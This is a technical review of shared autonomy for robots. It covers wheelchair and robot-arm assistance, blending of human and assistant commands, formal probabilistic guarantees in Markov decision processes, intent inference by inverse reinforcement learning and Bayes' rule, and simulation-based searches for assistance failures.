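# Shared autonomy for robots: learned intent inference and formal guarantees on what the robot does

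## Sharing control of a robot, and what a guarantee about it says

In shared autonomy, or shared control, a person's commands and an automatic assistant's commands jointly determine what a robot does. One of the first examples, according to Dragan and Srinivasa's *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), was Goertz's 1963 proposal for manipulators that could turn a crank inside a radioactive area despite the operator's imprecise input. Engineers now build such systems for powered wheelchairs, robot arms, surgical robots and drones. Some engineers concentrate on learning what the person wants from their inputs, and judge the system by how well people do with it in trials. Others write down in a formal language what the robot must do and must avoid, and compute assistance that provably meets these requirements, given a model of the robot, its surroundings and often the person.

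In *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016) consider a person steering a wheelchair across a room to an exit while a robotic vacuum cleaner moves about at random. The cleaner's movements follow fixed probabilities, which the designers have estimated from earlier observation but which the user either does not know or could not use. The user takes the obvious route to the exit, which carries a high probability of a collision. An assistant program that has the data on the cleaner can compute a safe route, but that route differs greatly from what the user asked for. Jansen and colleagues therefore look for a compromise that is safe enough and otherwise stays as close to the user's commands as possible.

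People may need help controlling a robot because, like the cleaner, they cannot see or judge a hazard. They may also be limited by the interface. Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, note that a joystick or keyboard offers only a few channels of input, while the arm it drives may have seven joints. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, add that the input is often noisy, which makes direct control tedious and many goals impossible to reach. In their experiment, users moved a robot hand across the table and up and down with two joysticks and closed it with a button, while the assistant turned the hand to fit the object. The 2012 review *Recent trends in assistive technology for mobility* reports that some people who would benefit from a powered wheelchair lack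 the cognitive and neuromuscular capacity to steer it by joystick through changing surroundings. For them, it recommends shared control together with a different interface.

### Switching and blending

In switching, control passes back and forth between the person and the assistant, and one of them has all of it at any moment. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) gives the example of an arm that clears a table into a box. Working alone, the arm succeeds in 85% of its attempts at small objects and 50% at large ones. With a remote operator at the controls, it succeeds in 95% and 75%. But operating the arm takes effort, and the operator can take over only while attentive. The paper therefore also models the operator's attention, and computes switching rules that trade the chance of completing the task against the operator's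 effort. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) accounts for the chance that a supervising person will use the override, and derives the switching rule with the lowest expected cost.

Blending mixes the two commands at every step instead. Dragan and Srinivasa write the mixture as (1 − α)U + αP, where U is the position the user asks for next, P is the position the program predicts the user wants, and α, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share. The wheelchair papers put the weight the other way round: their b is the person's share. They also mix probabilities of actions rather than positions. In each state s of the robot and its surroundings,

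combined probability of an action = b(s) × the person's probability + (1 − b(s)) × the assistant's probability.

Switching is the special case of blending in which b is always 0 or 1. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2020), which extends the wheelchair work, blends probabilities because commands can't always be averaged. If the user commands "up" and the assistant commands "right", no single command on the grid lies between them, but two sets of probabilities always have a weighted average. Probabilities can also represent the user's randomness, since the user may be unsure what to do or may be using a brain-computer interface that misreads some commands.

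Suppose the user, in a cell close to the cleaner, goes up with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, while the assistant would go up with probability 0.1 and right with probability 0.9. The designer does not trust the user's judgement there and has set b to 0.1, so the combined probability of going up is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. If the cleaner were far away, a b of 0.9 might be reasonable, and the probability of going up would be 0.73.

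Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) note in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* that a linear blend of two commands can be unsafe in clutter even when each command alone is free of collisions. For instance, if the person means to pass an obstacle on the left and the assistant on the right, the average leads straight into it. Drawing one of the two actions at random avoids averaging them, but a wheelchair that follows the user for two steps and the assistant for the next two can still end up on a path that neither would have taken. A safety proof therefore must cover the combined behaviour.

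### The wheelchair as a Markov decision process

These papers prove their results in a model called a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, including an initial state, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. For the wheelchair, a state is the positions of the chair and the cleaner, and the actions are left, right, up and down. Cubuktepe and colleagues use an 8 × 8 grid with one moving obstacle, which gives 2,304 states. Their wheelchair moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips to a neighbouring cell. The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the chair got there.

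A strategy (called a "policy" in many papers) gives the probability of each action in each state of the MDP. Researchers estimate the human strategy from a person's recorded commands, here using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods for inferring the costs or rewards that someone seems to be acting on. The assistant has its own strategy, and the formula above combines the two into a blended strategy.

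Fixing the strategy removes the choices from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, which consists of states and the probabilities of moving between them. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the sum, over all actions, of the probability that the strategy picks the action times the probability that the action leads to s′. Suppose that, from the cell near the cleaner, only "up" can bring the chair into the cell above, with probability 0.7, and that the cleaner enters that cell in the same step with probability 0.25. If the user steers alone, the chance of a crash there is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.14. Under the blended strategy, it is 0.17 × 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.03.

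Software for checking Markov chains extends this calculation to every path through the room to give the probability of reaching the exit without a crash. Jansen and colleagues recorded the commands of five people and report the results for one of them. The human strategy reached 0.546, below the 0.7 they had required, while the assistant's strategy reached 0.906 and the blended strategy 0.747. The blended probability is not a simple average of the other two, because b differs from state to state and each step changes where the next one starts.

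### The four parts of a guarantee

The full result for the wheelchair is that, in the model with 2,304 states, it reaches the exit without a crash with probability at least 0.7 if the user's commands follow the human strategy. This statement includes a property, a probability, a model and an assumption about the person, and a reader judging a similar claim should look for all four.

The property is that the chair arrives without ever sharing a cell with the cleaner. It doesn't include a deadline or cover comfort. Designers who care about time have to add a bound on it, as Cubuktepe and colleagues do for a surveillance drone. The property in a guarantee deserves a close reading because theorems in this field concern quite different things. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that their blending never leaves the robot stuck in one position, whatever the user does, unless the assistant exactly cancels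 every input. Banik and Hovakimyan's theorem concerns the cost of a switching rule. Tung and colleagues prove that a program will identify the object the user is reaching for with a probability the designer sets (95% in their experiments), under certain conditions on the layout of the objects and the noise in the joystick. None of these three results bounds the probability of a crash, so a robot that identifies the right cup can still knock over the glass beside it.

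The probability of 0.7 is a demonstration value. A wheelchair that could fail on three trips in ten would be too unreliable to be much use, and when Jansen and colleagues simulated the blended strategy, it avoided a crash in only about 70% of the runs. Calling a result a guarantee does not mean that the guaranteed probability is high.

The model includes how the chair slips and how the cleaner usually behaves. The proof's great advantage over testing is that it covers every path through this model, including paths that no test would happen to produce. But it doesn't cover a cleaner with new software or a child who runs into the room, because neither is in the model. The model also assumes that the assistant always knows the exact position of both machines.

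The assumption about the person is the least familiar of the four, since proofs about fully automatic machines do not need it. Jansen and colleagues say their guarantees hold "assuming that the user behaves according to the human strategy". Cubuktepe and colleagues point out that, as a consequence, the user must not change how they steer in response to the help.

### Averages and confidence bounds

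Most evidence about shared autonomy is weaker than a guarantee, and consists of good average results in trials. Javdani and colleagues had ten people pick up three objects with a robot arm, and found that people were faster and gave less input with the new method than with an older blending method. Four grasps failed, two with each method, but the experimenters discarded the data from those trials and had the users repeat them. The averages therefore describe only successful grasps, and give little idea of how often something goes wrong. *SWADAPT1* (Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues, 2021) measured failures directly. Experienced wheelchair drivers with neurological disorders drove three circuits of increasing difficulty, with and without an anti-collision module, while the researchers counted collisions. These counts are much closer to what a prospective user would want to know and, unlike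 the proof, involve real chairs and drivers. The result is still an average over those drivers and circuits.

A statistical confidence bound adds a margin of error to such an average. If n independent trials each end in success or failure, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that the observed success rate differs from the true rate by γ or more is at most 2·exp(−2nγ²). It takes 265 trials to be 99% sure that the observed rate is within 0.1 of the true rate, and 1,060 to be 99% sure that it is within 0.05. The bound requires no model of the room, but it applies only to conditions like those sampled, and a designer who alters the assistant has to run new trials.

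Cubuktepe and colleagues wrote that no existing blending method offered correctness guarantees beyond bounds of this sort. Their own method also relies on such a bound, at an earlier stage. They use the same inequality, and get the same figure of 1,060, to decide how much recorded input they need for the human strategy to represent the person reasonably well. Their proof then assumes that it does.

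### A remark about inverse reinforcement learning

When describing how they obtained the human strategy, Cubuktepe and colleagues mention in passing that Javdani and colleagues had already used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in shared autonomy, but object that this earlier work lacks "formal guarantees on the robot's execution". Both groups use maximum-entropy IRL, so the objection is to what the learned model is used for, not to learning from a person's inputs.

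Javdani and colleagues use the learned model to choose how the robot helps. The model assigns a probability to each possible goal based on the user's inputs so far, and the robot moves to lower the expected cost over all the goals. In the wheelchair work, the learned model represents the user in the Markov chain, and the designers compute assistance that makes the whole chain meet the requirement.

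The remark is accurate but a little harsh, since the paper aimed to make grasping quicker and easier. Javdani and colleagues claim no bound on collisions. The cost function in their experiment depends on the distance to the target and on how far the robot departs from the user's command, and they mention collision avoidance only as something that might improve performance. Adding a collision penalty would not have met the objection, because a large enough reduction in the other terms can outweigh any finite penalty. Guler and colleagues make a similar point, calling such terms soft constraints. Banik and Hovakimyan still describe blending and rule-of-thumb switching as lacking theoretical guarantees, although Fu and Topcu had by then shown how to compute switching rules for a formal requirement, and Cubuktepe and colleagues had done the same for blending.

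Both papers assume that people steer as they would have steered without help, and this assumption is more of a problem for the formal approach. In the experiment of Javdani and colleagues, some users who liked the assistance learned to give only light inputs, enough to direct the robot to the right object, and left the rest of the movement to the machine. When designers judge a system by trials, the results include the effects of such behaviour, whether good or bad. The wheelchair proof depends on the assumption, so the figure of 0.7 no longer follows if users behave this way.

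## Inferring what the user wants from their inputs

Both groups model the user with maximum-entropy IRL, which began with a study of taxi drivers. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used GPS records of 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, to infer the trade-offs the drivers made when choosing roads. They described each route by 22 counts, or features, such as miles driven on interstates and the number of hard left turns. The cost of a route is a weighted sum of these features, and the task is to find the weights.

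Many sets of weights explain the same routes equally well. If every weight is zero, for instance, all routes cost the same and whatever the drivers did was optimal. Ziebart and colleagues therefore consider all the probability distributions over routes that reproduce the drivers' average counts, and choose the one with the greatest entropy, which shows no preference beyond those that the averages require. In this distribution,

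probability of a route ∝ exp(−cost of the route).

A route that costs one unit more is about 2.7 times less likely, and routes of equal cost are equally likely. Some earlier models lacked the second property. Suppose three routes of equal cost lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. A model that assigns probabilities one junction at a time gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives each a third.

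A program learns the weights by adjusting them until the average feature counts they predict match the recorded ones. The model then provably does as well on average as the drivers by the drivers' own standards, whatever weights they really use, provided that those standards are a weighted sum of the chosen features. This result guarantees only that the model matches the drivers on average, and doesn't limit how badly an assistant may behave. For example, if hitting the kerb is one of the features and the drivers do it once in a hundred trips, the model will too.

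For a single trip, the model's predicted route only loosely resembles the real one. On 7,403 trips held out of the training data, the model's most likely route shared an average of 79% of its distance with the real route, compared with 72% for the route with the shortest expected travel time. The model's route matched at least 90% of the real route on only 53% of the trips.

### From costs to the probability of an input

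Javdani and colleagues apply the same idea to a joystick. Sequences of inputs take the place of routes, and each possible goal g has its own cost C_g(x, u) for giving input u when the robot is in state x. To find the probability of one input, the program has to add up the weights of all the sequences that could follow it. There are far too many to list, but a recursion that works backwards from the last step gives the total:

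Q_g(x, u) = C_g(x, u) + V_g(x′)

V_g(x) = −log Σ exp(−Q_g(x, u)), with the sum taken over all inputs u.

Here x′ is the state to which input u leads. The second line is a "soft" minimum: it starts from the cost of the cheapest input, and every other input lowers it a little. (For a joystick that moves continuously, an integral replaces the sum.) The probability of an input is then

P(u | x, g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u)).

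Suppose two objects are on a table in front of a robot hand, one to the left and one to the right, and the user can only press "left" or "right". For someone who wants the left object, let Q be 2 for "left" and 3.39 for "right". The soft minimum V is then 1.78, and the probability of "left" is exp(1.78 − 2) = 0.8. For someone who wants the right object, let Q be 0.85 higher for "left" than for "right", so the probability of "left" is 0.3. The model therefore allows for people who sometimes press the wrong button.

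Dragan and Srinivasa point out that learning such costs from data is practical only in low-dimensional spaces. For larger problems, such as steering an arm, they suggest simple guesses like the sum of squared velocities along the path. An assistant described as using IRL may therefore use costs that its designers wrote down rather than costs the program learned.

### Updating the probability of each goal

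Bayes' rule turns these probabilities of inputs into probabilities of goals. For a finite set of goals,

P(g | inputs so far) = P(inputs so far | g) × P(g) / the sum of the same product over all goals.

If the two objects start out equally likely, one "left" raises the probability of the left object to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.727. A second "left" raises it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09) = 0.877, if the hand has not moved enough to change the 0.8 and the 0.3. The rule divides probability only among the listed goals, so if the user is reaching for an unlisted third object, one of the two wrong objects will still have the highest probability.

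Dragan and Srinivasa use a shortcut that considers only where the movement began and where it is now, not the individual inputs. A goal is unlikely if the movement so far would be a long detour on the way to it. Suppose the hand has travelled 3 units and cost is distance. Object A was 3 units from the start and is now 2 units away, while object B was 6 units from the start and is now 3 units away. Although the hand is closer to A, reaching A by this route would take 2 units more than going directly, whereas the route to B involves no detour. B is therefore exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as A, with a probability of 0.88.

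With a joystick, however, the assistant also moves the hand, and the shortcut counts that motion as evidence of what the user wants. Suppose the user presses "left" once and then does nothing while the assistant moves the hand two more steps to the left. If the program counts those steps as presses, it assigns a probability of 0.95 to the left object. Javdani and colleagues describe this as positive feedback, in which the robot's own motion raises the probability of goals it already rated as likely. They avoid it by multiplying together only the probabilities of the user's own inputs. The robot's motion still has an indirect effect, because it changes the state x used to interpret the next input. For example, pressing "left" when the hand is already to the left of both objects is weak evidence of which one the user wants.

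### Choosing help while the goal is uncertain

The user's goal is a hidden part of the state, and the program has only a probability for each possible goal. This makes choosing the robot's actions a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), with the user's inputs as the observations. If the goal were known, the problem would be an ordinary MDP. Solving the POMDP exactly is intractable in general, because the program would have to consider how each possible move affects what the user does next and what that would reveal about the goal. Javdani and colleagues cite work by Fern and Tadepalli showing that the optimal choice is PSPACE-complete even for a much simpler assistant, which only suggests actions for a person to accept or reject. Nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for PSPACE-complete problems.

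Hindsight optimization is an approximation that treats the goal as if it would become known right after the next step. The program first works out each move's cost-to-go for each goal, meaning the total cost from that move onwards if the robot then acts optimally for that goal. It averages these figures using the current probabilities:

expected cost of a move = Σ P(g | inputs so far) × cost-to-go of the move for goal g.

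In the example, let moving left have a cost-to-go of 4 if the user wants the left object and 8 if they want the right one. The robot can also move the hand straight ahead, which the user's two buttons cannot do, with a cost-to-go of 5 for either object. If these costs stay the same at every step, the averages are as follows.

| Move | Left object wanted | Right object wanted | Average before any input | After one "left" | After two |
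|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.09 | 4.49 |
| Forward | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The robot moves forward at first. After one "left", moving forward is still slightly better, so it continues. It turns left once the probability of the left object passes 0.75, which happens after the second "left". A small penalty for departing from the user's command, like the one in the experiment, would make the robot turn sooner. With a penalty of 0.2, the cost of moving forward after the first "left" would be 5.2, and the robot would turn immediately.

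The figure of 5 for moving forward is slightly too low because it assumes the robot will know which way to turn after this step. If the user stops giving input, the robot won't know, and the true expected cost will be higher. The averages are therefore useful for ranking moves but not as an upper limit on the task's cost. Because of the same assumption, the method never chooses a move to gain information, such as pausing to see what the user does. Javdani and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the user provides information all the time anyway and would probably be frustrated if the robot kept asking for more.

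They compute the cost-to-go by assuming that the user will let go of the controls and the robot will finish alone. The learned model of the user then affects only the goal probabilities, so errors in it don't distort the costs. Because of this assumption, when the user gave no input in the experiment, the arm moved by itself to the position with the lowest expected cost, while the goal probabilities stayed the same.

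The paper also proves two theorems about objects that the robot can grasp in several ways. The first shows that if the arm moves exactly as commanded, the cost-to-go for an object is the smallest cost-to-go among its grasps. For example, if a cup's cost-to-go is 6 by the handle and 4 by the rim, its overall cost-to-go is 4. The second gives the corresponding result for prediction, where the program spreads the probability over all the grasps. Both theorems make the computation faster, but neither restricts where the arm may go.

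### Predict-then-blend

The older approach commits to one goal. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) describe it as a program that picks the most likely goal, computes a motion towards it and blends this motion with the user's command. They recommend that α, the robot's share of the blended command, depend on confidence in the prediction. Confidence may be the probability of the predicted goal, or it may be calculated from the hand's distance d to the goal, as 1 − d/D up to a cut-off distance D chosen by the designer and 0 beyond it. They call the assistance "timid" if α stays small even when confidence is high, and "aggressive" if α is large even when confidence is low.

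In the example, suppose α is the difference between the two probabilities. It is then 0 before any input, 0.45 after one "left" and 0.75 after two. The user therefore gets no help at the start, although moving forward would be useful whichever object they want. An aggressive version that picked an object anyway would have an expected cost of 6 instead of 5. After the first "left", it would move left at an expected cost of 5.09, so committing early does almost no harm by then.

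With two objects, the advantage of averaging therefore lasts for one or two inputs. Javdani and colleagues expect it to matter most in clutter, where no object may be clearly the most likely target until late in the movement. When the hand is directly between two objects, so that no move helps with both, their method behaves much like blending, and its help grows in proportion to confidence. Predict-then-blend is also simpler to build, and the ten people who tried both methods tended to prefer it, even though they were slower with it.

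Researchers still use the blending formula. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, combine the two commands with it and add a screen or a voice that tells the user which object the program has picked. In their study of 25 people, this reduced the number of corrections, but showing the probabilities of all the candidates did not consistently bring further benefit. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, convey the prediction through the arm's resistance. While confidence is low, the arm moves most easily in the predicted direction, and when confidence passes a set threshold, the arm pulls in that direction. Users of either system can notice a wrong guess sooner, but the blending formula does not prevent the robot from acting on it in the meantime.

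### Learning to assist without a list of goals

The methods described so far all need a list of goals and a model of how people steer towards each. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) requires neither, nor a model of how the robot moves. Its method trains a neural network by trial and error, with a person at the controls, to estimate the value of each action from the robot's observations and the user's commands. The only training feedback is a reward for doing the task. Such a network can learn patterns in a person's input that no designer specified, but the learned values are estimates, and the paper, presented as a proof of concept, proves no bound on the resulting behaviour.

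Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, trained a network to change the user's action as little as possible while satisfying constraints that apply whatever the goal is. It considerably improved people's performance on a simulated moon lander and a quadrotor. Like a safety filter, the network makes small changes to commands to satisfy constraints. But it learns to do this in training, so it usually satisfies the constraints, with no separate step to check each command before the robot carries it out.

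Diffusion models can also be trained without rewards, by learning from demonstrations to turn random noise into actions like the demonstrated ones. *To the Noise and Back* (2023) adds some noise to the user's command and has the model remove it, which pulls the command towards what a skilled operator might have done. Adding more noise strengthens this pull but preserves less of the user's command, until almost none of it is left. The paper acknowledges that users may well steer the robot into states absent from the demonstrations, and that the method has no component to deal with this.

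Diffusion models were also slow, because removing the noise typically takes hundreds of steps. *FlashBack* (2025) trains a model to produce a finished action in far fewer steps. It also warns that diffusion models for shared autonomy can produce actions that ignore the user's input. Like its predecessor, *FlashBack* learns what good actions look like and bases its claims on experiments.

### Assistants with pretrained models

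An assistant without explicit goals can correct a movement, but it can't plan the next part of a task. Since 2025, many researchers have gone back to identifying the user's goal explicitly, using pretrained models to generate the candidates. The change was quick. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found three that relied on large language models, all from 2024.

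*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes the simplest of the newer systems, in which the program only has to recognise objects. The system finds possible targets with a camera on the robot's hand, predicts which one the user wants and blends the commands. It needs no demonstrations or advance list of targets. Belsare and colleagues later added their screen and voice to this system.

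Recognising objects isn't always enough to infer what the user wants. *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who moves a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot. Even if the jar is closer to the laptop, anyone watching would guess that the pasta is going into the pot. Casper uses a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text and can answer questions about a picture. The model first lists plausible combinations of a skill and an object, such as pouring into the pot, then chooses one using pictures of the recent movement. Casper has the model repeat this choice several times in parallel, and makes a suggestion only if enough of the answers agree. If the user confirms it, the robot carries out the skill from its library by itself, then hands back control.

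In a study with 13 able-bodied people and three household tasks, users succeeded in about 89% of attempts with Casper, 76% with no assistance, and 45% with an older method that applies Bayes' rule to the user's inputs. The older method could handle only grasping, so Liu and colleagues let Casper choose the skill for it and left it to choose the object. Its low success rate therefore shows how little the inputs alone may reveal in such tasks, and is not evidence against Bayes' rule itself. Agreement among Casper's answers is not a probability of being right, because the answers all come from one model given the same pictures and can all be wrong in the same way. The real check in this design is the user's confirmation, which catches a wrong goal but not a badly executed skill.

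Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) return to Bayes' rule in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*. A language model reads a description of the scene and proposes goals such as "open the oven", replacing them as the task progresses. For each goal, the program computes the direction in which its assistance would move the arm and compares it with the user's input. It then multiplies the goal's probability by a factor proportional to exp(β × (similarity + 1)), where similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and the designers choose β. Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same exponential form, but here the designers wrote the similarity measure themselves, and the program learns no costs from the user. If the input points away from every proposed motion, the program leaves the user in full control.

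Fu and colleagues decide how many goals to consider by sampling proposals from the language model until an estimate of "coverage" reaches 0.95. The estimate is 1 minus the share of proposals that have come up only once, so 40 proposals would just be enough if 2 of them had come up only once. Coverage estimates the chance that one more proposal from the same model would repeat an earlier one, not the chance that the user's goal is on the list. It can reach 1 even if the model never proposes what the user wants.

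The language model also writes the code that moves the arm for each goal, and revises it after the user corrects a movement. Since this code can be wrong, the designers give the robot a share of only 0.1, and only once a goal's probability exceeds 0.8. In a study with 12 people, success rates and completion times were similar to those without assistance, but users spent less of the time steering, and 11 of the 12 preferred the system to the alternatives. One alternative, Casper, often guessed the wrong task and slowed people down when run with a different underlying model. Good results for such an assistant may therefore not carry over when its model is changed.

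Other systems use a vision-language-action model, which produces robot motions directly from camera images and an instruction. *SAPS* (2026) blends the model's motions with the user's and offers three rules for weighting them: the user takes over completely, both count equally, or the robot's share depends on how well the two agree. Under all three, the robot has full control when the joystick is idle, so letting go would not stop the arm. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes a spoken command as the goal and lets the model do the long reaching movements. Near contact, where such models tend to fail, the system prompts the user to step in, and it treats the joystick command as a measurement that shifts the model's next action. Neither system infers the task from the joystick alone, and *Assistron* leaves the pretrained model unchanged.

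*I See What You Want* (2026) infers the task with a model trained on recordings of people operating robots. The model describes in words both the current action and the larger mission it serves. When the user hands over control, the predicted mission becomes the instruction for a vision-language-action model, which continues the task alone. The instruction doesn't change until the next handover, so if the prediction is wrong, the robot pursues the wrong mission until somebody intervenes.

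These systems learn, or inherit from pretraining, far more about what people might want than a cost function over distances could represent, but the evidence that they work comes only from trials. Hagenow and colleagues name performance and safety guarantees for learning-based shared autonomy as one of five research priorities. They also warn that overly strict precautions can prevent a robot from adapting to its user. Most systems combine inferring what the user wants with deciding how the robot should help. *GUIDER* (2026) does only the first, computing probabilities for the possible grasps without a fixed list of targets, and leaves the second to another program. Designers could in principle verify that program while treating GUIDER's probabilities as guesses that may be wrong.

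## Where learned assistance fails, and which bounds it can carry

Even when a program's goal probabilities are exactly right, the move with the lowest expected cost can carry a high risk of collision. For the robot hand with an object on either side, after the user has pressed "left" twice, moving left has an expected cost of 4.49 and moving forward has a cost of 5. Suppose moving left also carries a 5% risk of hitting a glass, while moving forward carries none. If the designers give a collision a cost of 8, the risk adds 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, and moving left still has the lower expected cost, at 4.89. If they give it a cost of 20, the expected cost of moving left rises to 5.49, and the robot moves forward.

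Each setting implies a limit on acceptable risk without stating it. Leaving collisions aside, moving left lowers the cost by 0.507, so the robot moves left whenever the collision risk is below 0.507 divided by the collision cost. That limit is 6.3% for a collision cost of 8 and 2.5% for a collision cost of 20. The limit also changes with the scene. With the collision cost still at 20, if clutter raised the cost of moving forward from 5 to 7, the robot would accept a risk of up to 12.5% on the left. These limits apply to each move separately, so ten moves at 2.5% each give a 22% chance of at least one collision.

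Designers can make the tolerated risk explicit by adding a constraint. The robot then discards every move with a risk above, say, 1%, and picks from the rest the one with the lowest cost-function value. It still needs a reliable estimate of each move's risk and a fallback for when no move meets the limit. Javdani and colleagues had no collision term in their cost function, but designers can add such a constraint to hindsight optimization.

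### Two safe commands, one collision

Blending can steer the robot into an obstacle that the user and the assistant would each have avoided, and no choice of weight fully solves this. Suppose the obstacle is one metre wide, and the user steers to pass one metre to the left of its centre while the assistant steers to pass one metre to the right. If the user's share is b, the blended path passes 1 − 2b metres to the right of the centre and hits the obstacle whenever b is between 0.25 and 0.75. The path clears the obstacle if b is smaller, but then the assistant overrides the user's safe route, and if b is larger the user gets hardly any help.

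Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, traces this dilemma to the order of the steps. The assistant first picks its single best route, and the system then averages that route with the user's command. By then the assistant has discarded its other routes, including any safe one close to the user's.

His alternative, probabilistic shared control, keeps all the routes and looks for the best match between the two parties. In a simplified version, where each route is just a position to the left or right of the obstacle,

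probability of a route ∝ its weight × exp(−(distance from the user's route)² / 2γ).

The weight measures how safe and efficient the route is, and γ sets how far the robot may depart from what the user wants. Suppose the assistant's best route, one metre to the right, has a weight of 0.7, and a slightly longer route, 1.2 metres to the left, has a weight of 0.3. With γ = 0.5, the products are 0.013 for the right and 0.288 for the left, so the robot passes on the left, near the user's own path. The full version also treats the user's future path as uncertain and includes the people moving around the robot. It picks the most probable combination of the robot's route, the user's path and the other people's movements.

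Trautman proves that linear blending is the special case in which the user and the assistant each have only one likely route. When either has several, the blend is in general not the best combination by his measure of safety, efficiency and agreement with the user. He also objects that predict-then-blend systems count the user's input twice, once in the prediction and again in the blend, and he sees no sound way to correct this by adjusting the weights.

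Trautman writes that his method needs no rules of thumb, but this is slightly overstated, because someone has to choose γ. In the example, any γ above about 2.3 would send the robot to the right. A poor γ still leads to a safe route, though the less preferred of the two, whereas a poor b leads into the obstacle. This protection comes from the assistant's model, which gives almost no weight to routes through obstacles, so it is only as good as that model. Trautman proves no bound on the probability of a collision and ran no experiments.

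A simpler remedy is a safeguard that ignores unsafe commands. In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016), Trautman describes a robot heading to a service elevator, with its way blocked by a crowd waiting for another elevator. The operator hears the other elevator coming, knows that the crowd is about to clear, and steers straight ahead. The safeguard rejects this command and sends the robot along the wall, where it gets caught at the edge of the moving crowd. Trautman's method keeps a small probability for the path through the crowd, so it can follow the operator. This is a thought experiment, and an operator who had misheard would be steering the robot into people, but it shows that a safeguard can make the robot do worse when the operator has information the robot lacks.

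### Searching for failures in simulation

User studies usually miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 500 grasps has a 6% chance of appearing in a study of 30 grasps. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) therefore had a program search for failures in simulation, using the public code for hindsight optimization.

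Each scenario consists of the positions of two bottles in a 25 by 20 cm area and the path of a simulated user. The user steers in a straight line to one bottle, but the program can shift five points on this line sideways by up to 5 cm each. A scenario's score is the time the robot takes to reach the intended bottle, with a limit of 10 seconds, so high scores mean poor assistance.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that collects many different bad scenarios, because simply maximizing the score would produce a user who always steers the wrong way, which is neither likely nor informative. The algorithm sorts scenarios into a grid by the distance between the bottles and how far the user strays from the straight line, and keeps only the slowest scenario in each cell. After 100 random scenarios, it repeatedly picks a stored one, changes it slightly, and simulates the result.

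With 10,000 simulated scenarios per run, MAP-Elites filled 63% of the grid's cells, random sampling filled 48%, and CMA-ES, a standard optimizer that looks for the single worst case, filled 39%. When the grid used an estimate of the user's rationality instead of the deviation from the line, MAP-Elites still filled 63%, but random sampling filled only 22%. Random sampling does badly because the distances between randomly placed bottles cluster around a middle value, and almost any random disturbance makes the user look irrational. It therefore rarely produces scenes with a nearly perfect user, where a failure is most informative.

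Predictably, the robot often settled on the wrong bottle when the user's path was very crooked. But it also failed with a nearly perfect user when one bottle stood close behind the other and the user wanted the back one. The robot stopped at the front bottle and stayed there, even though the user kept steering towards the one behind it.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis found two causes in the code. First, the cost function is constant far from a target and falls near it, so when the hand reached the front bottle, the program assigned a probability close to 1 to that bottle being the goal. This is the indirect effect of the robot's own motion on goal inference. Second, the simulated user pushed more gently as the hand neared the next point on the path, and the assistant's motion cancelled the remaining input. When the researchers removed the falling part of the cost function, the robot reached the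 right bottle. Pushing the joystick fully also freed the robot, so a real user could eventually reach the right bottle, but only by working against the assistance.

The same search tested blending with one bottle, an obstacle in front of it, and the robot's share of control fixed at 0.6. Collisions occurred even with a nearly perfect user, when the user and the robot chose opposite sides of the obstacle, as Trautman had predicted. Hindsight optimization had almost no collisions, and those few came from simulator delays. It was also faster, averaging 6.7 seconds in runs without a collision, compared with 7.95 for blending. But the test favored hindsight optimization, because one bottle left no doubt about the goal and the robot followed its own collision-free path, using the user's input only as evidence of what the user wanted. The result shows that a robot in full control can avoid a known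 obstacle, but it is little evidence about whether control can be shared safely.

These maps show where failures exist but not how often they happen, because each cell holds only the worst scenario found, which may be one bad case among thousands of good ones. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the failures with a real arm and joystick, so those failures are not artefacts of the simulator.

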